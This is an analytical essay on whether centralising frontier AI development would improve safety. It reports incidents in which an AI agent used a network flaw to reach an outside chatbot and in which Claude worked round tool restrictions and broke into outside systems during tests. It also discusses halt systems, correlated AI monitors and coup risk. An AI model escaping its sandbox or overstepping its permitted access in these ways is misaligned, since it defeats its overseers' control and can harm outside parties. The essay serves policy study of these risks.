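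The next pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

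In August, OpenAI had set a rule for when its monitoring system flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. Either the rule did not cover the September alert, or staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for carrying out a decision to stop models. It connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop too. In September, though, people took hours to decide, so a faster switch would have saved little time.

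The company also reviews models as they move from research to staff use and then to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the safeguards for each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Reviewers therefore have to assess the model and its safeguards before it moves on. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is not good enough.

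Several independent developers would find this hard to copy, because each would have to install a halt system and all would have to agree on who could use it. OpenAI paused for two weeks despite competition, which may have discouraged a longer stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and that OpenAI was pausing some work, but that neither was stopping. A monopoly could stop for a year without losing customers. Whether it would depends on pressures from inside the project and from the government above it.

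### Teams that compete for the same computers

As Forethought warned, teams within one project may still race each other. They would compete for computing power, for staff, and to have their method chosen for the next model. Suppose two teams are working to the same deadline, and the director will pick the design with the higher score. Each team can spend the last three weeks on safety tests or on raising its score. If one team skips the tests, the other has a reason to skip them too, as a rival company would.

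The director can end this race much more easily than a government can end one between companies. For example, the director could refuse to consider a design that had not passed the tests, or give both teams a share of the credit whichever design won. OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it decided to move safety research to its secured systems first. But the director has to want to spend time on safety and know when a team has skipped a test or done it badly.

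### Rewards for what managers can measure

Effort can drift away from safety even if no team is trying to beat another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides time between several tasks, some of which a manager can measure better than others. If the manager pays a bonus for the tasks that are easier to measure, the worker spends more time on them and less on the others, although the manager may value the others just as much.

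Suppose a team's work is worth its hours of capability research multiplied by its hours of safety research, because neither is much use without the other. On a flat salary, the team works 40 hours a week and divides them equally, which gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. The director then pays a bonus for higher scores on capability tests. The team now works 50 hours, 42 on capabilities and 8 on safety, and the value falls to 42 × 8 = 336. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an essential task can't be measured, it may be best to pay no bonus for the measurable one.

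Capability research is relatively easy to reward, because a test can show within hours that a model has improved. Safety is harder to reward, because careful and careless teams both usually avoid accidents, so their visible results are the same. Suppose a careful team has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a careless team has a 5% chance. A director who starts out thinking that a team is equally likely to be either should be only 51% confident that it is careful after one year without an accident, and only 60% confident after ten.

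Better safety tests help, but if the director rewards a low rate of deception in automated audits, staff will work on reducing that rate and may neglect dangers the audits do not cover. Holmström and Milgrom suggested assigning easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A separate safety team on flat salaries would have no bonus to chase, but it would still need time and information from the capability teams, whose bonuses would depend on other things.

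This mechanism does not require competitors, so merging companies would not remove it. A merger would also take away a useful measurement. An outside evaluator can now compare several developers' incident rates and ask why one rate is twice another, but there would be no similar developer to compare a single project with.

### When the people who must deliver also judge safety

Suppose halting a project would do 10 units of harm to its leaders, through delay and lost prestige, and, for simplicity, 10 to society as a whole. An accident would do 50 units of harm to the leaders and 1,000 to society, including the leaders. The leaders are better off halting only if they think an accident is more than 20% likely, but a halt is worthwhile for society once the probability exceeds 1%. If the probability is between 1% and 20%, sensible leaders who follow their own interests will continue when they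 should stop.

A separate safety body could use the lower threshold. It might be too cautious, however, because people would blame it for an accident but not for a useful medicine that arrived a year late. Companies today usually leave the decision to their leaders, who at OpenAI can reject the internal safety group's recommendations.

A whole government agency, the US Atomic Energy Commission, had this conflict. Congress created it in 1946 to control American nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress also gave it the job of encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations while licensing those stations and protecting the public from them.

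The conflict soon affected a decision about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a company wanted to build on Lake Erie, near Detroit. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The Commission issued a construction permit two months later and at first refused to publish the advisers' letter. In response, Congress gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis in 1957 and required its reports on reactors to be public.

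In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The plate was a late addition meant to make the reactor safer, so the accident does not prove that the advisers had identified the right danger. The case is better evidence of how the Commission treated uncertainty, since it committed to the site without the further information its advisers had asked for.

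Distrust of the Atomic Energy Commission grew in the early 1970s, when some of its own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems it was defending. In 1974 Congress split the agency in two, giving research and promotion to one successor and licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Separation did not immediately change how the regulators worked. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old agency.

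The Atomic Energy Commission more closely resembles a government department that sponsors a national AI project and also decides whether the project is safe than a laboratory that trains its own AI. It is a poor model of such a laboratory because private companies built and owned most of the reactors it licensed. A government that creates a national AI project would probably face the same conflict on a larger scale, because its own prestige and military plans would depend on the result.

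### When critics cannot see the work

A project that holds the world's most dangerous models has good reason to keep secrets. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and makes it easier for the project to break a rule without defending the decision.

In December 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission deliberately broke its normal practice at its Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state. The plant released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military experiment meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium production from a distance. Workers usually let used uranium fuel cool for about three months before processing it, so that most of the iodine could decay. For the experiment, they waited only 16 days and did not filter the exhaust. People who lived downwind learned of the release in 1986, after the government published thousands of pages of records about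 the site.

In 1949, the people who approved the release could waive the nuclear weapons plant's precautions without persuading anyone outside a small group. An AI project would not have to be as secret, and could publish its safety standard and its record of exceptions while protecting its model weights and training methods. However, a description of how a model got round a safeguard can help someone repeat it, so officials would often have a plausible reason to withhold the most useful evidence.

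Staff who can see the work may also fear the consequences of talking about it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three people around the beginning of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's independent review. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link their dismissal to METR, but Korbak said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR.

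Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In a joint letter, the three warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use them to justify giving outside auditors less access. The company signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so it has not cut off outside auditors altogether. Whatever the reason for the firings, researchers who lose a job at OpenAI can look for work at another developer. If a single project did all frontier development, a researcher who angered its leaders would have no comparable employer to go to, and so would have more to lose by raising a concern.

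Forethought also argues that a single project could start with strong formal checks, but its leaders could more easily drop them later. The checks would be a matter of policy, and the project wouldn't need them to stay in business. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do so, since rival developers would no longer exist.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

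A secret project can appoint its own reviewers, but they may all have the same blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss a particular kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the probability that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as high. Once the first reviewer has missed the flaw, the chance that the second also misses it is 60%, instead of 20%.

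Adding more reviewers of the same kind may hardly help. Their judgments would have a correlation of 0.5, for example, if in half of all cases they shared whatever assumption decides the result, so that they all found the flaw or all missed it, and in the other half they judged independently.

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw if independent | All miss it if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
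| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The project can add any number of similar reviewers without reducing the share of missed flaws below 10%. A third reviewer from outside, whose errors were independent of the first two reviewers' errors, would reduce it from 12% to 2.4%. Even if such a reviewer missed half of all flaws, the share would fall to 6%, lower than a third expert insider could achieve.

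People in one project tend to become more alike. They have the same training and depend on the same leaders for promotion, and each new reviewer may read the previous reviewer's conclusion before starting. Reviews by AI could be even more correlated if a project uses one model to monitor copies of itself. Reviews at separate companies are not fully independent either, but they would differ to some extent anyway, while a single project has to create those differences. It could do this by keeping one team from seeing another's conclusions, or by paying outsiders to look for flaws that insiders have missed.

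### Deadlines without a commercial rival

A single project can be rushed even if no company is competing with it, since politicians and officials also set deadlines. The US space agency NASA had a national monopoly on human spaceflight when it lost two space shuttles and their crews.

*Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber seals did not work properly in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

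The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found failures throughout the chain of command. The senior officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first recommended against launching. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, tended to keep serious problems to themselves and try to solve them. In 1985, a manager there had imposed a launch restriction because of the seals and had then waived it for flight after flight. Some of NASA's safety staff worked under the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check.

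NASA's single chain of command did not give its leaders a full view of the work. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, asked how likely the space shuttle was to fail. Estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. At that rate, it had about a 70% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a disaster, so its success on those flights was only weak evidence that the managers were right.

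NASA was also under pressure to fly more often. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that this schedule strained the whole programme. Some of the pressure was commercial, because the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites.

By 2003 the important deadline was political. NASA had exceeded its budget for the International Space Station, and the government had made clear that the agency must finish the core of the American section on time. NASA set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for the last main part, and its managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date.

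On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The wing failed when *Columbia* returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The investigation board, chaired by Harold Gehman, reported that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. The board also thought that the 2004 deadline had influenced how managers treated loose foam. As with *Challenger*'s seals, NASA had come to accept a known fault because earlier flights had survived it.

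The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Managers could then no longer waive a safety requirement to meet a deadline, which hiring more safety staff alone would not prevent.

The board also looked to organisations that had done better, including the US Navy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy introduced a certification programme called SUBSAFE. Project managers cannot depart from its requirements without approval from independent engineers, and separate auditors check that the work matches the records. The only submarine the Navy has lost since, *Scorpion* in 1968, was not certified. A single organisation can therefore keep a strict standard for decades,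 but the Navy had a clear idea of what makes a hull leak, and AI developers do not yet understand misalignment that well.

NASA is good evidence that a monopoly can cut corners for reasons of its own. It is weaker evidence of how often monopolies do so, because investigators study disasters much more closely than projects that go well. The shuttle also endangered mainly its crew, whereas the people who set an AI project's deadline could be imposing the risk on everybody else.

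A national AI project might face a deadline because of the reason it was created. Forethought warns that if a government merged its AI companies to stay ahead of China, it might find it politically harder to slow down when it most needed to. NASA missed its 2004 deadline for the space station and did the work later, but a president who had promised the public a decisive lead might be less willing to accept a delay.

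### Rules that people break or fail to enforce

An organisation can also break its own sensible rule even when it has no competitor and no urgent deadline. In 1945 and 1946, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico received fatal doses of radiation from the same ball of plutonium. The laboratory's history, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), covers both accidents.

On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around the plutonium to find out how close it was to a chain reaction. Each brick brought it closer by reflecting neutrons back into the metal. Daghlian dropped one onto the pile, which started a brief chain reaction, and he died 25 days later. Japan had announced its surrender six days earlier than the accident, so the race to end the war does not explain it.

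Los Alamos responded by setting up a committee to review such experiments. It required at least two people, two radiation monitors with alarms, and an emergency plan. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment to colleagues with the same plutonium. He used a screwdriver instead of spacers to keep the two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived.

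The new precautions ensured that a scientist would not be alone and would hear an alarm, but a slip of the hand could still start a chain reaction. After the second death, Los Alamos stopped doing this kind of work by hand, and its scientists ran the experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. Their safety no longer depended on an expert following the approved method. A halt system that acts on the machines instead of relying on each researcher's program uses the same idea.

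These accidents happened in a small group handling a physical object, and everyone in the room knew at once that something had gone wrong, whereas AI developers may not learn of a failure for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked round restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm, and it notified each agency. Fortune reported that one action from July took about two months to detect and report.

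A more serious case took longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to run offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for its first report in July, but had missed some tests with internet access.

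Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious as the first four. The search was far more thorough than people could have managed by hand. But it relied on Claude to notice what other copies of Claude had done, so the reviewer and the model under review may have shared some blind spots.

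Anthropic had the records of the January incident and full authority to inspect them, but it found the missing transcripts only when it was gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

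## What centralising does to foreign rivals, security and political power

Merging the American companies would also affect people outside them, including the Chinese government, spies who want to copy the models, and citizens who might need protection from whoever runs the project. Forethought considers these effects separately in its December 2024 research note, which favoured keeping several projects, and is as unsure about security as about the race with China. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean either merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

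People who want a national project usually give China and its spies as the main reasons for having one.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for centralising AI development in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to decide the military balance, so he treats building it as a defence project. A private company probably cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service whose top priority is stealing the model weights. Doing so would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, some of which only a government can provide.

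On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that developers may need to "spend some of our lead" on a delay when test results look ambiguous, and that rival companies would struggle to agree on one. He also fears that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

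The project need not be a formal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines companies merging more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with the government, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He admits that the government might manage this badly, but considers start-ups a worse choice.

Aschenbrenner expected officials to be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. It could still start by then. The US government has become much more involved, with the White House Accord and the National Security Agency's request to pause cryptography research, but the companies remain separate and still compete. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role, and proposed a bipartisan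 commission to work out what that role should be.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved, had already urged Congress, as its top recommendation, to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to serve a project first.

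These measures would not require any companies to merge, so several contractors could accept the funding and keep racing each other. The recommendation also attaches no safety conditions to the funding. It could therefore produce the speed Aschenbrenner wanted without the single chain of command that was supposed to make it safe.

The Commission has kept its focus on AI. *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026) describes a trip on which its members discussed AI with Chinese officials and others. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as the report's main subjects.

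Some other proposals would rely on many organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended in a joint report that the United States build its own alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the Washington research institute CSIS argues that AI advances need a network of firms more than secluded groups of scientists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single project for frontier training, but the United States would share it with its allies.

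### How pooling computers could buy time

Forethought's analysis of the race with China treats the American lead as time that could be used for safety work. If the best American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, it can stop for up to six months of safety work before China catches up. If merging the American companies and pooling their computers brings progress forward by three months, the lead grows to nine months. The merged project could use the extra three months for safety work, slowing down when the models became dangerous.

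The gain is easy to lose, as this invented example shows.

| What happens | American lead |
|---|---|
| The companies stay separate | 6 months |
| They merge and gain three months | 9 months |
| They merge, but China also pools its computers and gains three months | 6 months |
| They merge, but bureaucracy costs them four months | 5 months |
| They merge, China pools too, and bureaucracy costs four months | 2 months |

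Merging could also allow a longer pause, even if it brought no extra computers. If one American company is a month ahead of a second and six months ahead of China, it can pause for only a month before losing its place. A merged project could pause for all six months. Separate companies could do the same under a common rule, but someone would have to impose it.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that pooling American computing power in one project would give it four to five times as much as the largest existing project had. The computing power used in the biggest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would put the project about a year ahead of the trend. If it also spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, it could be two years ahead. It would then need 7.4 gigawatts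 of power, more than New York City uses on average.

A year's growth in computing power does not necessarily produce a year's lead in ability. Berg and Ho point out that developers have to spend time on smaller experiments before a very large training run. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies. Forethought adds that a merger could reduce innovation. In the online discussion of the note, one reader blamed slow progress in nuclear fusion on funders who had backed a single reactor design. Another thought the cause was a lack of good enough magnets and materials.

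China's gain from pooling its AI computing power would depend on how much of it the country's largest project already had. If that project had a third, pooling would triple what it could use, which equals about 9.5 months of growth when computing power grows fourfold a year. Pooling in the United States would multiply the largest American project's computing power by 4.5, which equals about 13 months of growth, so the American lead would grow by 3.5 months. But if China's largest project had only a sixth of the country's computing power, China would gain 15.5 months from pooling, and the American lead would shrink by 2.5 months.

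### Whether a national project would start the race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. China would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China could keep up, and the project would give the United States little advantage. If they could not steal it, China might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

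This makes a long lead more dangerous than it appears in the table above. A country that still hopes to win has less reason to risk a war than one that expects to lose. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States could give China that hope only by keeping the race close, but a close race leaves no spare months for safety. Winning would also be dangerous, because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could overpower the government at home.

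Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A country does better by holding back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

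In the payoff table for developers A and B, by contrast, cutting safety was better whatever A believed about B. The difference depends on the value of being the sole winner. If that value rises from 2 to 9, a country needs to be at least 50% confident in its rival to cooperate, and if it rises above 10, no level of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because they think the winner would still face war, loss of control or the end of democracy. A government that considered those dangers small would get a different answer from the same formula.

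Another of their examples shows why inspection matters. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. They will build it. If inspections lowered the 20% to 5%, they would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections could work because a project this large would be hard to hide. A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* likewise compares the huge computers needed for training to uranium enrichment, the step in making a nuclear bomb that outsiders can best monitor. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

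Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk attacking if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

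Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner's plan leaves out the hardest steps. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking an attack, then make China accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. They also doubt that China is racing. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not publicly behave as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. An American crash programme might persuade China to start racing.

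A secret Chinese programme would not show up in public statements, so this is weak evidence. The House report adds some evidence about China's public strategy. It describes the spread of open-weight models as a deliberate, state-supported attempt to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That is clearly competition, but giving models away is very different from hiding a decisive weapon.

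Nobody has created a national project, so events since 2024 have not tested whether one would provoke China. The rivalry has intensified anyway. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported in June that witnesses had told a House committee that decades of stolen technology had strengthened China. But the two governments have set up the hotline for AI incidents that Amodei welcomed in November, so some cooperation is possible even without a general agreement to slow down.

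### Protecting one project or several

A merger would leave fewer systems to defend. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen by foreign spies in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 27%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance, and it could probably get more help from the intelligence services.

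However, Forethought expects a single project to attract stronger and earlier attacks, because China would see it as a sign that the United States was putting everything into AGI. In the example, the merger still improves security unless the extra attacks raise the project's risk above 27%.

A crash programme might also employ far more people. In the online discussion, one of the note's authors imagined three companies of 100 people each being replaced by a single project with 1,000. If each person had a 0.05% yearly chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 14% with 300 people and 39% with 1,000. Vetting would have to cut each person's risk by 70% to offset the larger staff.

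Readers disagreed about whether the government could protect several projects as well as one. One reader argued that spies need to break into only the weakest company, and that every extra project adds people who might talk. The author replied that each project only has to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. The author expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to security level 4, and perhaps level 5. In RAND's system, level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority ones.

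Another reader objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. If a single project develops faster, its models will be more dangerous on that date, and its security team will have had less time to prepare. Comparing them when their models reach the same ability would be fairer. Early attacks might also matter less, since a stolen model that cannot yet automate research or help make weapons gives a thief little advantage.

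Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure the companies are now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Even if that is true, a government project would not necessarily be safe. Katzke and Futerman note that Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and that putting everything in one secure place makes it easier for an enemy to destroy it all in a single attack.

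Forethought suspects that a merger would be better at stopping criminals and small states from stealing the weights than at stopping China. Extra security could keep out a weak attacker, but China has more skill and would have more reason to keep trying.

Tighter security would also not prevent distillation. The House report found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. A single project could limit distillation by not selling access to its best model, but then the public would lose access too.

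### Who could restrain a single project

Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power, partly because it could limit access to the best models. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, or customers will go elsewhere. A monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the strongest for itself. Businesses, journalists, courts and foreign governments would then have much less capable AI than the people they might need to challenge.

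Another reason is that centralising removes rivals that could expose misconduct. For example, the director could train the project's AI to secretly obey their orders, even illegal ones. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and thinks it would be easier to hide in a single project. Outside evaluators could still look for secret loyalties if the project let them in.

A merger would also bring the developer closer to the government. A president has limited time and could work much more closely with one project than with five. The government and the project would become less independent of each other, and the project would gain access to public money and state powers.

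Aschenbrenner answers that armed forces already have the power to seize control of a country, and that courts, elections and a lawful chain of command prevent them from doing so. Nobody tries to make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies their own arsenals. This is a good argument against letting private executives command military AI, but the comparison with the armed forces is weakened by the fact that an army needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them can refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that an AI company's leaders might be able to carry out a coup without their employees, because AI would have replaced most of the staff. The leaders of a government project could be in the same position.

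A charter could impose limits on the project. Forethought suggests restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, and making its risk assessments more open. If the president and the director both wanted to break such a charter, customers could complain, but they would have no other supplier. Board members could object, but the president might be able to replace them. Congress could cut the budget, although the multiyear contracts that the US-China Commission wanted would weaken that threat.

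This can happen even when the limit is a law. In 1978 Congress required the government to get a special court's approval before it spied on people in the United States for foreign intelligence. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without that approval. The public learned of this only in December 2005, from the New York Times. The programme came under the court's supervision in January 2007.

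The check partly worked. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify that the programme was legal and prepared to resign, and the president agreed to change it. Their refusal limited the programme, which the court had been unable to do. A journalist's sources later made the programme public. An AI project that had automated most of its staff would have fewer people who could refuse to cooperate or talk to the press.

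Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Outsiders would need to confirm that it did, since the director could have trained it to make an exception. A charter would also be harder to ignore if an independent body controlled something the project needed, such as the electricity supply to its data centres. But no charter can rule out officials taking over that body too.

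Keeping several companies would not by itself prevent concentration. The leader might automate its research first and pull so far ahead that the others could no longer compete. Forethought suggests making such a company accept outside oversight and sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. These rules also depend on the government, but rivals would have strong reasons to report a breach.

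### How firmly Forethought opposes centralising

Forethought argues against centralising mainly because of the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship, but its strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field do, and acknowledge that a higher estimate might change their overall judgement.

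Suppose a merger would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% and raise the chance of a dictatorship from 5% to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger does more harm than good. If it instead lowered the chance of a takeover from 40% to 30%, the same increase in the risk of dictatorship might be worth accepting. However, a merger that made China race harder might not lower the chance of a takeover at all.

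The verdict also assumes that the government could regulate several companies well enough to limit racing between them, and that it could and would secure several projects. Two years later, such regulation looks harder than the note suggested, since the White House Accord is voluntary and Congress has not agreed on an alternative. Without government help on security, the projects may stay below security level 4, which neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has promised to reach alone.

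These disappointments do not clearly favour a merger, because the same government would have to run the merged project. Forethought therefore expects that where one arrangement would work well, the other would tend to as well, and thinks that how well either is run matters more than the number of projects.

Forethought argues that rising training costs favour fewer developers but not necessarily just one. It is responding to some people who think there is no real choice because these costs will centralise the industry anyway. If training a model costs 100 and the market is worth 250, two companies can split the market equally and each make a profit of 25. Antitrust law also discourages a monopoly, and a government that wants military AI can hire several contractors, as it does for aircraft.

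## Arrangements between one project and many

Several developers can keep competing while one body controls part of the work, such as training the largest models or deciding which models may be released. Governments could also change a race without giving anyone such control, for instance by funding a cautious public developer or getting developers to publish their findings. The arrangements below, however, all take a decision away from individual developers.

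### One regulator over several developers

Boeing and Airbus compete, but neither can sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and the regulator can ground it later. Amodei proposed a similar system for frontier AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), three months before calling for a slowdown. A qualified third party would test each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it.

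Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. It would bind companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to report on its risks every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, then publish its own assessment.

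A government agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, used an unqualified evaluator or one with a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

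Cutting safety is less profitable when a regulator can block the models of developers who do it. In the payoff table for developers A and B, cutting safety gains A 20. If the regulator catches A and blocks its model, A loses everything the model would have earned, which is 70 if B takes care and 30 if B also cuts safety. When B takes care, A therefore does better by taking care once the regulator catches more than 29% of models whose developers cut safety. When B cuts safety and isn't caught, the regulator has to catch more than 67%. A regulator that catches half would keep developers taking care if they already do, but might not change an industry that already cuts safety.

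The June proposal does not limit speed, so each developer still gains by being first with a model that passes. None of the remedies Anthropic lists would stop a developer from training a model. Amodei proposed limits on speed in September, as part of the call for a slowdown.

A regulator can also do little about developers outside its jurisdiction, so one careless developer abroad could still account for most of the risk. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, though Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on a model's capabilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

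The regulator would not set the standard either, because each developer would still write its own safety framework. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies write a common hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would copy the way American officials classify nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal would answer more of the questions on which developers now disagree, but the agencies would themselves have to agree on the answers.

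### How the US government came to control releases

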